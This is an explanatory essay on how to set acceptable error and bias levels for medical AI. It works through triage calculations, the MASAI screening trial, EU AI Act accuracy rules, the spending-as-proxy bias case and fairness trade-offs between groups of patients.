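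*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) discusses an app advertised as 99.8% accurate at detecting melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. A program that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well, because melanoma is rare in the general population. If 20 of every 10,000 users had melanoma, that program would be right about the other 9,980, or 99.8%.

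The headline of the news story that Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues cite described the figure more specifically, as the accuracy rate "in ruling out cancer". That could mean the share of cleared people who are free of melanoma. This measure has the same weakness, though it sounds like a better measure of safety. The table compares the useless program with an imaginary tool that works fairly well, with 97% sensitivity and 80% specificity, in a skin clinic where melanoma is much more common.

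| | Clears everyone, general public | Working tool, skin clinic |
|---|---|---|
| People tested | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Melanomas | 20 | 500 |
| Melanomas found | 0 | 485 |
| Healthy people cleared | 9,980 | 7,600 |
| Overall accuracy | 99.8% | 81% |
| Cleared people who are free of melanoma | 99.8% | 99.8% |

The program that finds no melanomas has the higher overall accuracy, and the two programs perform equally well at ruling out cancer. A buyer who required at least 99% accuracy would therefore reject the only program that finds any melanomas.

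Even if melanoma were common, overall accuracy would still be a flawed measure, because it counts a missed melanoma and a false alarm over a harmless mole as equally bad. A missed melanoma can be fatal, while a false alarm usually leads to an anxious wait and another appointment. A usable tolerance therefore needs sensitivity and specificity, a description of the people tested, and some judgment of how much worse one error is than the other.

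### The treatment threshold

Doctors faced this problem long before AI, because they often have to treat patients without being sure of the diagnosis. In 1975 the American physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published a rule for deciding how sure a doctor must be before treating. The rule applies to sending an ambulance as well as to giving a drug.

Suppose a caller has an emergency with probability *q*. Let C(FP) be the cost of a false positive, which here means sending someone to hospital unnecessarily, and C(FN) the cost of a false negative, which means leaving someone with an emergency at home. "Cost" means all the harm an error causes compared with the right decision, including pain, death, lost time and lost money.

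If the service sends the caller, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − *q*, so the expected cost is (1 − *q*) × C(FP). If it doesn't, the expected cost is *q* × C(FN). Sending is better when the first expected cost is smaller than the second. The two are equal at one particular probability, the treatment threshold *p*:

(1 − *p*) × C(FP) = *p* × C(FN)

*p* = C(FP) / (C(FP) + C(FN))

If a missed emergency is 19 times as bad as a needless referral, the service should refer anyone whose risk of an emergency is above 1/20, or 5%. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1%.

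The threshold is the level of risk a service has explicitly chosen to accept. A service that sets it at 1% has decided to leave at home callers who have, for example, a 0.8% chance of an emergency, knowing that about 1 in 125 of them will have one. Those misses are part of the policy and don't show that anyone made a mistake. The threshold depends only on the consequences of the two errors. The tool's accuracy and the frequency of heart attacks affect the probability that the tool assigns to each caller, but they don't enter the formula for the threshold.

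The rule works only if three conditions hold. First, the probabilities must be accurate, so that about 2 in 100 of the callers whom the tool puts at 2% really are emergencies. If their true rate is 6%, a service with a 5% threshold will leave them at home when, by its own standard, it should send them in. Second, the harm from each error must be roughly constant, which it won't be if the ambulances run out. Third, there must be only two options. In 1980 Pauker and Kassirer extended the rule to cases where a further test is possible, with patients in a middle band of risk tested before anyone decides on treatment. On a phone line, a nurse's call-back within the hour could serve as that test.

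### Net benefit and the triage calculation

A treatment threshold tells a service what to do with one caller. To compare two ways of handling all callers, Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin proposed a measure called net benefit in 2006:

net benefit = (true positives / *n*) − (false positives / *n*) × *p* / (1 − *p*)

Here *n* is the number of people assessed, true positives are the ill people who were referred, and *p* is the treatment threshold. The fraction *p* / (1 − *p*) equals C(FP) / C(FN), so multiplying the number of needless referrals by it gives the number of missed emergencies that would be equally bad. If one missed emergency is as bad as 50 needless referrals, every 50 needless referrals cancel the benefit of finding one emergency.

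*Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* (Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues, 2026) gave figures of 84% sensitivity and 34% specificity for chest-pain triage in a Swedish survey. A nurse with that accuracy finds most emergencies but refers 66 of every 100 people who could have stayed at home. We can compare her with a hypothetical AI that has 80% sensitivity and 60% specificity, using 1,000 callers of whom 100 are emergencies.

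| Per 1,000 callers | Nurse | AI | Difference with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies referred | 84 | 80 | 4 fewer |
| Emergencies missed | 16 | 20 | 4 more |
| Needless referrals | 594 | 360 | 234 fewer |

The AI misses 4 more emergencies than the nurse but spares 234 people a needless referral, or 58.5 people for each extra miss. It is therefore better than the nurse only if a miss is less than 58.5 times as bad as a needless referral. This is the case for a service whose treatment threshold, the risk above which it refers people, is higher than about 1.7%. A more cautious service, with a threshold below that, would do better with the nurse.

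With a break-even figure of 58.5, a hospital board can choose between the AI and the nurse without agreeing on exactly how much worse a miss is than a needless referral. If one member thinks a miss is 10 times as bad and another thinks it is 40 times as bad, both should prefer the AI. They need to resolve their disagreement only if their values fall on opposite sides of 58.5.

Plausible values can easily favour either the AI or the nurse, as a rough calculation shows. The earlier example assumed that 2 in 100 missed heart attacks end in a preventable death and valued preventing a death at £2 million, which puts the cost of a miss at £40,000, counting only deaths. If a needless referral costs £800 in staff time, ambulance use and the patient's lost day, a miss is as bad as 50 needless referrals, and the AI is the better choice. If it costs £400, a miss is as bad as 100, and the nurse is the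 better choice. Few hospitals know the cost of a needless referral precisely enough to tell these cases apart, so a board in this position should admit that the calculation has not settled the choice.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues raise a deeper objection to weighting errors this way. Multiplying one kind of error by a factor assumes that a patient's death can be weighed against the efficiency of a health system, and some philosophers deny that. The objection has some force, but refusing to choose a factor doesn't avoid the trade-off. Any service that leaves some callers at home has accepted some missed emergencies in return for fewer referrals, and anyone can calculate from its records how many of one it accepted for the other. Stating the factor explicitly at least lets patients see the trade-off and object to it.

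### Referring everyone

Vickers and Elkin also compared each model with the simplest policies, treating everyone and treating no one. On these figures, neither the nurse nor the AI does well in that comparison. The table gives net benefit per 1,000 callers, so a score of 44 is as good as finding 44 emergencies with no needless referrals.

| One miss counts for | Treatment threshold | Nurse | AI | Refer everyone |
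|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 needless referrals | 9.1% | 24.6 | 44.0 | 10.0 |
| 40 needless referrals | 2.4% | 69.2 | 71.0 | 77.5 |
| 100 needless referrals | 1.0% | 78.1 | 76.4 | 91.0 |

The nurse does better than the AI in the bottom row, but referring everyone does better than either, because too many of the callers they clear are emergencies. The nurse clears 322 callers, of whom 16 (5%) are emergencies, and the AI clears 560, of whom 20 (3.6%) are. Someone who thinks a miss is 100 times as bad as a needless referral should refer callers whose risk of an emergency is above 1%, and so should want all of these people to go to hospital. Anyone who thinks a miss is more than 27 times as bad should prefer referring everyone to using the AI.

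Most health services could not refer everyone, because the emergency department would fill with healthy people and the seriously ill would wait longer. Each additional needless referral would then do more harm than the last, so the formula, which treats them all as equally harmful, underestimates the total harm. A service that rules out universal referral for this reason can still use the 58.5 to choose between the nurse and the AI. But it should be suspicious of anyone who rejects the AI because a miss is 100 times as bad as a needless referral, yet accepts the nurse's 5%.

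The AI's figures also describe only one setting of its threshold. If its operator could raise its sensitivity to 84% by letting its specificity fall to 50%, it would miss no more emergencies than the nurse and still avoid 144 needless referrals. Rejecting a model because of one setting may therefore mean losing a good tool. But changing the threshold can alter many decisions. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested this in several sets of health data. In 99,492 records of diabetes patients at American hospitals, moving the threshold reversed the decision for up to 49% of patients. If a hospital changes a tool's threshold after a trial, the trial's results may no longer apply.

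### How the setting changes the verdict

The break-even of 58.5 holds only where 1 caller in 10 is an emergency. The same nurse and AI give very different results where emergencies are more or less common.

| Emergencies per 1,000 callers | Extra misses with AI | Needless referrals spared | AI is better if one miss counts for less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 | 257.4 | 643.5 needless referrals |
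| 100 | 4 | 234 | 58.5 needless referrals |
| 500 | 20 | 130 | 6.5 needless referrals |

The break-even equals the gain in specificity divided by the loss in sensitivity, multiplied by the number of well callers per emergency. Here the gain is 26 percentage points, the loss is 4, and there are 99 well callers per emergency, so the break-even is 6.5 × 99, or about 644.

If a health authority decides that one missed emergency is as bad as 100 needless referrals, it should prefer the AI to the nurse on a general advice line where 1% of calls are emergencies. It should prefer the nurse where the rate is 10%, and more strongly where it is 50%, as it might be on a line for people who have already had a heart attack. An approval simply "for chest-pain triage" is therefore too broad, because the tool does more good than harm in only some of the settings it covers. The rate can also change after approval.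 If a public campaign persuades more people with mild pain to ring, emergencies become a smaller share of calls, which favours the AI.

The table assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same in every setting, which is only roughly true. Callers who have had a heart attack before may describe their symptoms more clearly, or may have unusual symptoms that rarely appear in training data from the general public. Checking how much accuracy differs in a given setting would require local testing.

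### Errors of unequal severity

Two tools can have the same sensitivity and specificity while one causes far more deaths, because some misses are much worse than others. For example, two tools might each miss 200 of 1,000 emergencies. If missing a major heart attack leads to a preventable death 20% of the time, and missing a less severe emergency does so 1% of the time, the tool that misses more of the major heart attacks will cause more deaths.

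| Per 1,000 emergencies | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Major heart attacks missed | 20 | 100 |
| Lesser emergencies missed | 180 | 100 |
| Preventable deaths | about 6 | 21 |

Both tools have 80% sensitivity, but Tool B's misses lead to more than three times as many deaths. Assigning the same harm to every false negative hides this difference. The remedy is to estimate the harm of each type of miss separately, or to set a stricter limit for the worst type, such as no more than 2 in 100 major heart attacks missed, whatever the overall sensitivity. This matters particularly for AI, because a model may miss an easy case that any nurse would catch. The harm from false alarms also varies, from the nuisance of an unnecessary blood test to the lasting damage an unnecessary operation can do.

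Replacing a nurse with a tool that has the same average error rate can also change who is harmed. If each misses 16 of 100 emergencies, they might miss the same 16 people, and nobody is worse off. But if they miss entirely different people, the tool catches 16 whom the nurse would have missed and misses 16 whom she would have caught. Because a missed benefit counts as harm, the tool has harmed the second group even though the total number missed is unchanged.

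Whether that should count against the tool is debatable. Before the calls come in, every caller faces the same risk under either arrangement, so most people would probably have no preference. The answer changes if someone could have predicted who the 16 would be, for instance because most of them belong to one patient group.

### Non-inferiority margins and the MASAI trial

No trial can prove that two services are exactly equal. A result of "no significant difference" is not enough either, because a trial with 50 patients would produce that result for almost any two systems. Researchers therefore choose a non-inferiority margin, the largest shortfall they will accept, before the trial starts. Afterwards they calculate a confidence interval, a range of true differences reasonably compatible with the results. The new system passes if even the worst end of that range is within the margin.

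MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening, is a good example because it measured something close to actual harm. In ordinary Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram, and Lund University notes that such specialists are in short supply. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to screening with AI support, in which the AI marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.

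The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are breast cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The preset margin was 20%. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported these results:

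| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers of stage T2 or above (larger tumours) | 38 | 48 |

The rate of interval cancers with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is below the limit of 1.20, so AI-supported screening passed. The confidence interval also includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, although the best single estimate is a 12% reduction.

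A 20% margin is easier to judge as a number of cancers. Twenty per cent of 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women is about 0.35, so the researchers were prepared to accept up to 35 extra interval cancers for every 100,000 women screened, or about one for every 2,800. The results are compatible with a range from about 62 fewer to 32 more per 100,000. With a 15% margin, the same data would have failed the test. There is no statistical reason to prefer 20% to 15%. The choice depends on what the service gains in return, here mainly radiologists' time, and on how bad it is for a woman to learn of her cancer months later than she might have.

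A percentage margin can also permit very different amounts of harm in different services. If 10,000 of 100,000 callers to the chest-pain line have emergencies, the nurse with 84% sensitivity misses 1,600 of them. A 20% margin on misses would allow 320 more, about nine times as many as the same percentage allows in breast screening. Anyone setting a margin should therefore state it as a number of people harmed as well as a percentage.

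The margin can be chosen using net benefit instead of borrowed from earlier trials. On the chest-pain line with 10% emergencies, the AI's specificity is 26 points higher. If a miss counts for 40 needless referrals, that gain outweighs a loss of up to 5.9 points of sensitivity. If a miss counts for 100, it outweighs a loss of only up to 2.3 points. The AI's actual loss of 4 points would fit within the first margin and exceed the second. But an AI can be officially non-inferior and still almost certainly worse at finding emergencies, as it would be if a large trial with a margin of 5 points found a shortfall between 3.2 and 4.8 points.

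MASAI's figures on tumour type are reassuring about severity. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers, fewer large ones, and fewer outside the luminal A subtype, which is usually the least aggressive (43, compared with 59 in the other group). These counts are small, and Gommers and colleagues present them as descriptive, but a tool that missed fewer mild cancers and more serious ones would probably have produced the opposite pattern. The higher sensitivity needs a little more caution, because screening that finds more slow-growing cancers, some of which would never have caused trouble, raises sensitivity without preventing any harm. The interval cancer rate is therefore the better guide.

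The trial supports using AI to decide which mammograms need a second radiologist. It provides no evidence for removing the first radiologist, because a radiologist still read every mammogram in the AI group.

### The AI Act's "appropriate level of accuracy"

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their life, but it sets no figure. When the European Commission requested technical standards for the Act, it described accuracy as a system's ability to do the task it was designed for, which is broader than the share of correct answers. It also wanted assessments to consider risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Providers, the companies that develop a system and put it on the market, must document and justify the metrics they used and state the expected accuracy overall and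 for relevant groups of people.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that four choices determine whether a system meets this duty, and that each involves a value judgement as well as a technical one. The first is the choice of metric. In the triage example, where 10% of callers have emergencies, overall accuracy is 39% for the nurse and 62% for the AI. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, is 59% for the nurse and 70% for the AI. Both metrics favour the AI, and both implicitly weigh missed emergencies against needless referrals. Overall accuracy treats one miss as equal to one needless referral. Balanced accuracy treats a miss as equal to 9 needless referrals when 10% of callers have emergencies, 99 when 1% do, and 1 when half do. There is no ethical reason for the badness of a missed heart attack to depend on how common emergencies are among callers.

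Providers must then decide how to balance several metrics. A popular option is the F-score, which combines sensitivity with precision, the share of alarms that are correct. An adjustable parameter gives one of them more weight, but its effect is not proportional, so even someone who knows how much more sensitivity matters will struggle to set it correctly. An auditor will find it even harder to infer the developer's priorities from the score. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues favour reporting each metric separately. This makes the trade-off visible, but the provider must still decide how low each metric may go.

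The third choice is which data to test on. Developers usually try to give the test set the same proportions of, for example, men and women or healthy and ill people as the full data. Matching several characteristics at once takes a very large dataset, and a test set that matches only approximately may have the right share of women and the right share of Black patients but hardly any Black women. When one patient supplies several photographs, putting them all in either the training set or the test set gives a better idea of how the tool will perform on new patients. Developers can estimate uncertainty by drawing many new test sets at random from the existing one and seeing how much the score varies, but this cannot reveal errors on kinds of patients the original data left out.

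The Epic Sepsis Model, a tool used in American hospitals, shows how much the test data can matter. Bellibatlu and colleagues recount that it passed internal benchmarks, but when outside researchers checked it in 2021 on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts in 18% of all stays. Epic revised the model in 2022 and 2023.

The last choice is the acceptance threshold, the level of measured performance that is good enough. The obvious method is to compare the system with people, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that after choosing the comparator, a provider must still decide whether the system has to outperform it on every metric and how to treat uncertainty in the scores. They think the answer depends on the system's role. A melanoma tool that replaces dermatologists' yearly checks of high-risk patients should outperform dermatologists, but a lower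 standard may be enough for one that only supplements visits to a general practitioner. Requiring superiority, as in the first case, seems too strict as a general rule. MASAI's margin would have allowed a slightly worse result in exchange for saving radiologists' time, and many people would find that reasonable.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that uniform numerical thresholds cannot work under the Act, and they expect the technical standards to cover procedure and leave the hard choices to providers. Their conclusion is convincing for a law that also covers education and policing, but less so for a single use in a known setting. A regulator could set a minimum sensitivity for adult chest-pain triage, or publish how many needless referrals should count as much as one miss, and let providers calculate the rest. Without a figure of this kind, the Act will leave the acceptable miss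 rate as open as ISO 14971 does.

### When the accuracy duty reaches medical devices

The EU has postponed the AI Act's accuracy duty along with its other requirements for high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act and took effect on 27 July 2026, moved the starting date for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It moved the date for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Those uses include triage of emergency patients, so a chest-pain tool might face the December 2027 date.

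Medical devices remain within the Act's high-risk rules. As the law firm Taylor Wessing explains, industry associations wanted device law to be the only route to compliance, and the European Parliament proposed removing devices from the Act's direct requirements. The final law made that change only for machinery. An AI device counts as high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it, as it does for the great majority. Some low-risk devices that manufacturers certify themselves may not count as high-risk.

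The amendment also lets the Commission limit the accuracy duty where product law already gives equal or better protection. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where providers can skip particular requirements of the Act on this ground. Products on the market before the starting date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private clinic could therefore keep using an old triage tool for years without the accuracy duty applying to it.

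The standards that would help providers interpret "appropriate" are also late. Only one of the requested standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by 21 October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide to the Act's timetable updated that day. The accuracy standard was still in development.

A separate revision of device law could change the position again. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, dated 16 December 2025, would make device law the main framework for medical AI and leave the AI Act a limited role. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee kept most of the original proposal. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* reported on 25 November 2026 that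 the full Parliament would vote in December. National governments must also agree before the proposal becomes law. If it does, how much error Europe tolerates in a medical AI system will depend mainly on the older test of whether the system's benefits outweigh its risks.

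## How much bias to accept

An average miss rate does not show how misses are divided between groups of patients. Suppose existing care for a disease misses 20% of cases in group A and 30% in group B, and the two groups have equal numbers of cases, so it misses 25% overall. A new system could lower the overall rate to 19% but raise the rate in group B to 33%.

### Unequal errors, unequal benefits and the wrong target

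The most familiar kind of bias is unequal error, as when a tool misses more heart attacks in women than in men. Benefits can be unequal even when errors are equal. Two callers may both get correct advice to go to hospital, but it is less useful to the one who lives two hours away and has no car. Bias can also come from the target developers choose for a system to predict. If that target understates what one group needs, the system's errors may look equal when measured against it.

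Equal errors and equal benefits conflict whenever existing care is unequal. Suppose existing care misses 20% of cases in group A and 30% in group B. A system that misses 18% in both groups has equal errors, but it prevents 2 misses per 100 cases in group A and 12 in group B. A system that misses 12% in A and 22% in B prevents 8 per 100 in each group, but leaves the 10-point gap unchanged. Most people would not call the first system biased against group A, because group B had the greater need. Anyone who defines bias as unequal benefit has to make an explicit exception for greater need.

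"Equal errors" is ambiguous too. Suppose a test has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity in two groups of 1,000 people, with 200 ill people in one group and 100 in the other. In the group with more disease, the test raises 160 correct alarms and 80 false ones, so a third of its alarms are false. In the other group, it raises 80 correct alarms and 90 false ones, so more than half are false. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* points out that no imperfect test can equalise the miss rate, the false-alarm rate and the share of alarms that are wrong when disease is more common in one group, but argues that equal rates of underdiagnosis are still desirable. That seems right for triage, where a miss is usually much worse than a false alarm, but it would be a poor choice for a test that leads straight to risky surgery.

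### When health spending stood in for illness

The best-known case of a badly chosen target comes from American programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to pick candidates. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital, using data on 43,539 White patients and 6,079 Black patients.

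The software put forward everyone above the 97th percentile of its risk score. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8, so a Black patient had to be considerably sicker to qualify. This happened because the software predicted next year's health spending and treated it as a measure of health need. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less a year, so even accurate predictions of spending would understate how ill they were. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower spending, including practical barriers to getting care, lower trust and discrimination.

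This software would have passed most routine checks. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, care in the following year cost $35,541 per Black patient and $34,059 per White patient, so the scores predicted spending about equally well for both groups. The software also did not use race as an input, so deleting race from the data would have changed nothing.

To estimate the effect, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. The Black share of automatic candidates rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained new versions of the software that differed only in what they predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the software predicted total spending, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of chronic conditions that flared up. Switching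 to chronic conditions made the software worse at finding expensive patients, since its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all spending instead of 16.5%. That matters to an insurer who wants to cut costs, but hardly matters to a programme for sick people.

Doctors made the final decision about many of these patients but did little to correct the scores. Black patients were 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with the 18.3% that random enrolment at each level of the score would have produced, a difference well within chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each level would have produced 26.9%. A clinician who sees only the score and a summary of the record may be unable to tell that the tool predicts the wrong thing, so developers have to check this before they build it. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* calls the problem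 "label bias" and asks developers whether what they predict is an appropriate stand-in for patients' outcomes or needs.

### Knee pain that the standard scale missed

A different choice of target can also expose a bias in existing care. Radiologists grade knee arthritis from X-rays on a standard scale, and the grade influences who is offered treatment such as a knee replacement. Black patients and low-income patients report more pain than others with the same grade. Some people concluded that the extra pain came from causes outside the knee, such as stress.

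Researchers from Stanford, Harvard, Berkeley and the University of Chicago tested that explanation in work published in 2021, according to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). They trained a model on knee X-rays to predict how much pain patients reported, instead of the grade a radiologist would give. The radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of the racial gap in pain, while the model's predictions accounted for 43%. The results for income and education were similar. Much of the pain that the grades don't explain therefore seems to come from features of the knee that are visible on an X-ray but missing from the grading scale. Models did worse when the researchers removed Black, poorer or less educated patients from the training data, even though the amount of data stayed the same.

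More than half of the gap remained unexplained, and the study did not test whether patients do better when surgeons use the model's scores. But a model that matched every radiologist's grade would have been 100% accurate by the usual test, and it would still have passed on the whole disparity.

### Four rules and three systems

As with accuracy, an AI's bias should be compared with existing care, which has disparities of its own. Allen, Wilkinson and Savulescu (2025), in *When Is It Safe to Introduce an AI System Into Healthcare?*, consider an imaginary chatbot that explains surgery to patients before they consent to it. They note that human clinicians also sometimes give patients inaccurate or biased information, and that expectations of the chatbot should reflect this. They also ask hospitals to make sure harms and benefits are fairly distributed, but this doesn't specify what a fair distribution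 is.

Suppose a hospital can replace the care described at the start with one of three systems. All three raise the same number of false alarms in each group, and a miss is equally harmful in either group.

| | Misses in group A | Misses in group B | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing care | 20% | 30% | 25% | 10 points |
| System 1 | 8% | 25% | 16.5% | 17 points |
| System 2 | 18% | 18% | 18% | none |
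| System 3 | 5% | 33% | 19% | 28 points |

Four plausible rules lead to different choices:

| Rule | Choice |
|---|---|
| Lowest average | System 1 |
| Equal error rates | System 2 |
| Priority to the worse-off group | System 2 if the priority is strong, System 1 if it is mild |
| No group worse off than now | System 1 or 2, but not System 3 |

A hospital that gives priority to the worse-off group has to decide how much more a miss in that group counts. For every 1,000 cases in each group, choosing System 2 over System 1 prevents 70 misses in group B and causes 100 more in group A. System 2 is therefore better only if a miss in group B counts more than about 1.4 times (100/70) as much as a miss in group A. A hospital that cares only about whichever group does worst doesn't need this weight. It would choose System 2, whose highest miss rate in either group is 18%, compared with 25% and 33%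 for the other two systems.

The choice under the lowest-average rule depends on the groups being equal in size. If group B has fewer than about 27% of the cases, System 3 has the lowest average, although it treats group B worse than existing care does. For example, with 20% of cases in group B, System 3 misses 10.6% of all cases and System 1 misses 11.4%. An average gives a small minority very little protection, and many of the groups people worry about are small.

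The gap between the groups is a useful warning sign but a bad limit on its own. A rule that a new system must not widen the existing gap would exclude System 1, whose gap is 17 points. But System 1 finds 5 more of every 100 cases in group B than existing care does. If it were the only system available, group B would miss out on that improvement under this rule because group A would gain more.

The rule that no group may be worse off avoids both problems and is a sensible minimum. A hospital still needs a second rule to choose between Systems 1 and 2, and it has to decide which groups count. If it divides patients finely enough by age, sex, race, language and other illnesses, almost any change will leave some group worse off. Small groups are also hard to measure. With only 100 cases from group B, a trial can't reliably distinguish System 2's 18% from System 1's 25%. A hospital can make the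 rule workable by naming the groups in advance, setting a non-inferiority margin for each, and requiring enough cases to test it.

Developers often do not check their models for bias. Bellibatlu and colleagues compared how well a model ranked patients in different demographic groups. They measured the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the outcome a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the records of American diabetes patients, they found a gap of 0.262 between groups, which is more than half the difference between guessing and a perfect score.

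### The objection to levelling down

If equal error rates were the only goal, a system that missed 30% of cases in both groups would be preferable to existing care, which misses 30% in group B but fewer in group A. The system would close the gap by harming group A without helping group B, which philosophers call levelling down. The objection is that a change that harms some people and helps nobody cannot be an improvement, so equal error rates cannot matter in themselves.

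Developers who try to reduce bias can make a model worse by accident. According to research cited by Bellibatlu and colleagues, penalising a model during training for differences between groups makes it perform worse within those groups. If a developer reports only that the gap has shrunk, the model may have got worse for everybody, particularly the group for which it used to perform well.

One egalitarian reply is that equality is only one value among others. The philosopher Larry Temkin holds that levelling down makes things better in one respect, because it removes an unfairness, without making them better overall. This view is consistent, but it gives a hospital no reason to level down. Another reply is that unequal care causes harms that a miss rate doesn't measure. If patients in group B learn that the hospital's new tool works best for other people, some may stop coming, and their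 disease will go undetected. That can be a good reason to prefer a more equal system, but only because group B is then better off, which means the hospital isn't levelling down.

The most important reply in practice concerns incentives. If a developer can sell a tool only once it works for everyone, the developer has a strong reason to collect data on neglected groups. Refusing the tool today then harms group A for a while and helps group B later. The strength of this argument depends on how long the delay lasts and whether the developer collects the data. A regulator could perhaps create the same pressure by setting a deadline while group A uses the tool.

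The philosopher Derek Parfit's Priority View gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off, without valuing equality for its own sake. The extra weight is limited, so a large enough benefit to others can outweigh a benefit to the worse-off. The view never supports levelling down, because no one gains from it. It can still support choosing System 2 over System 1, because group B gains 7 points. Sacrificing average accuracy for fairness is not levelling down in cases like this one, though people sometimes describe any such sacrifice that way.

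### Selective deployment

If a system works for one group but not another, a hospital could use it only for the first group. Vandersluis and Savulescu (2024), in *The selective deployment of AI in healthcare*, compare this with delaying the system until it works for everyone and with releasing it to everyone because it works for most. Their first example is breast cancer, which about one man develops for every 100 women. Men also differ from women in their hormones and in how the disease appears. Researchers at the University of Cambridge built a tool to predict treatment outcomes from the records of almost a million women, and left men out.

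Vandersluis and Savulescu give four reasons for offering the tool to women but not men. First, there is a strong case for helping women as soon as possible. Second, leaving men out makes them no worse off than before. Third, including them on the basis of sparse data might harm them. Fourth, making women wait would deny many people a large benefit to spare a few a disadvantage that the delay would not remove.

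Melanoma is a harder case. In the US it affects about 30 light-skinned people for every dark-skinned one, which partly explains why data on dark skin are scarce. A history of worse care and abusive research has added to the shortage. The model behind Google's DermAssist, a phone app that suggests what a skin problem might be, was trained on 16,530 samples, of which only 46 showed the darkest of six skin types. Only one of the 4,146 samples used to validate it did. Vandersluis and Savulescu do not claim to know whether the app has harmed anyone. They argue that if it would do dark-skinned users more harm than good, it should be offered only to light-skinned users while its makers urgently collect more data. But if it merely raised more false alarms, and these brought more people to a specialist in time, they argue that it should be available to everyone, with accurate figures for each group.

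The obvious objection to selective deployment is that people who already get worse care would wait longer for better care. Vandersluis and Savulescu accept that these people deserve priority, but propose helping them in other ways, including cheaper and faster access to dermatologists, better training for clinicians and faster data collection. They admit that selective deployment could reward companies for building a product for the majority and vaguely promising a later version. They want regulators to check that a company has a good scientific reason for leaving a group out and that it carries out its plan to include the group on time. The argument is much weaker without such enforcement, particularly for a company as rich as Google, which could probably have paid for more data.

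The argument also assumes that care for the excluded group stays the same. A clinic that buys a skin app may employ fewer dermatologists, and people who can't use the app would then wait longer to see one.

Gallifant, Bitterman and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical debates amidst flawed healthcare artificial intelligence metrics*, doubt that anyone knows which patients a system works for. Developers usually establish this with test data, under the most favourable conditions the system will meet. A system that fails for some groups on test data may be relying on accidental patterns that will also fail the favoured group in the clinic. Gallifant and colleagues therefore recommend first running systems silently alongside ordinary care and judging them by patient outcomes. This raises the standard of proof for selective deployment but does not refute it. "Validated for light skin" should mean that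 light-skinned patients did at least as well in real use.

It can also be hard to identify the people a system fails, because they may not belong to any familiar group. Goetz, Seedat and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization*, describe software that checks each patient individually, for example by measuring how uncertain the model is or how much the patient differs from its training data, and refers doubtful cases to a clinician. They warn that this software can fail in the same way as the model, and for the same patients. They recommend keeping a human involved whenever the result directly affects a patient. *Mitigated deployment strategy for ethical AI in clinical settings* proposes a compromise between exclusion and unrestricted release, in which everyone gets the system but the clinic adds extra human checks for groups the system serves badly.

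The hospital with three systems could use a different one for each group. If it uses System 3 for group A and keeps existing care for group B, it misses 350 of every 2,000 cases (1,000 from each group). That is fewer than the 380 it would miss by using System 3 for everyone, but more than the 330 it would miss by using System 1 for everyone. The best combination is System 3 for group A and System 2 for group B, which misses 230 cases and leaves both groups far better off than they are now. The error rates would be 5% for group A and 18% for group B, so a strict egalitarian would still object. The hospital would also have to identify each patient's group correctly and be legally allowed to act on it.

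### Experiments that change only the patient's identity

Researchers test language models for bias by changing the patient's identity and keeping the rest of the case the same. For example, the audit *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) used this design in its main study, which covered 24 model configurations and 56 cases. Each case appeared under eight identities, combining four races and two sexes, and the researchers compared every answer with the one for a White man with the same condition. Some versions stated the patient's race and sex, while others only hinted at them through a name, which can reveal bias that appears only when race isn't stated.

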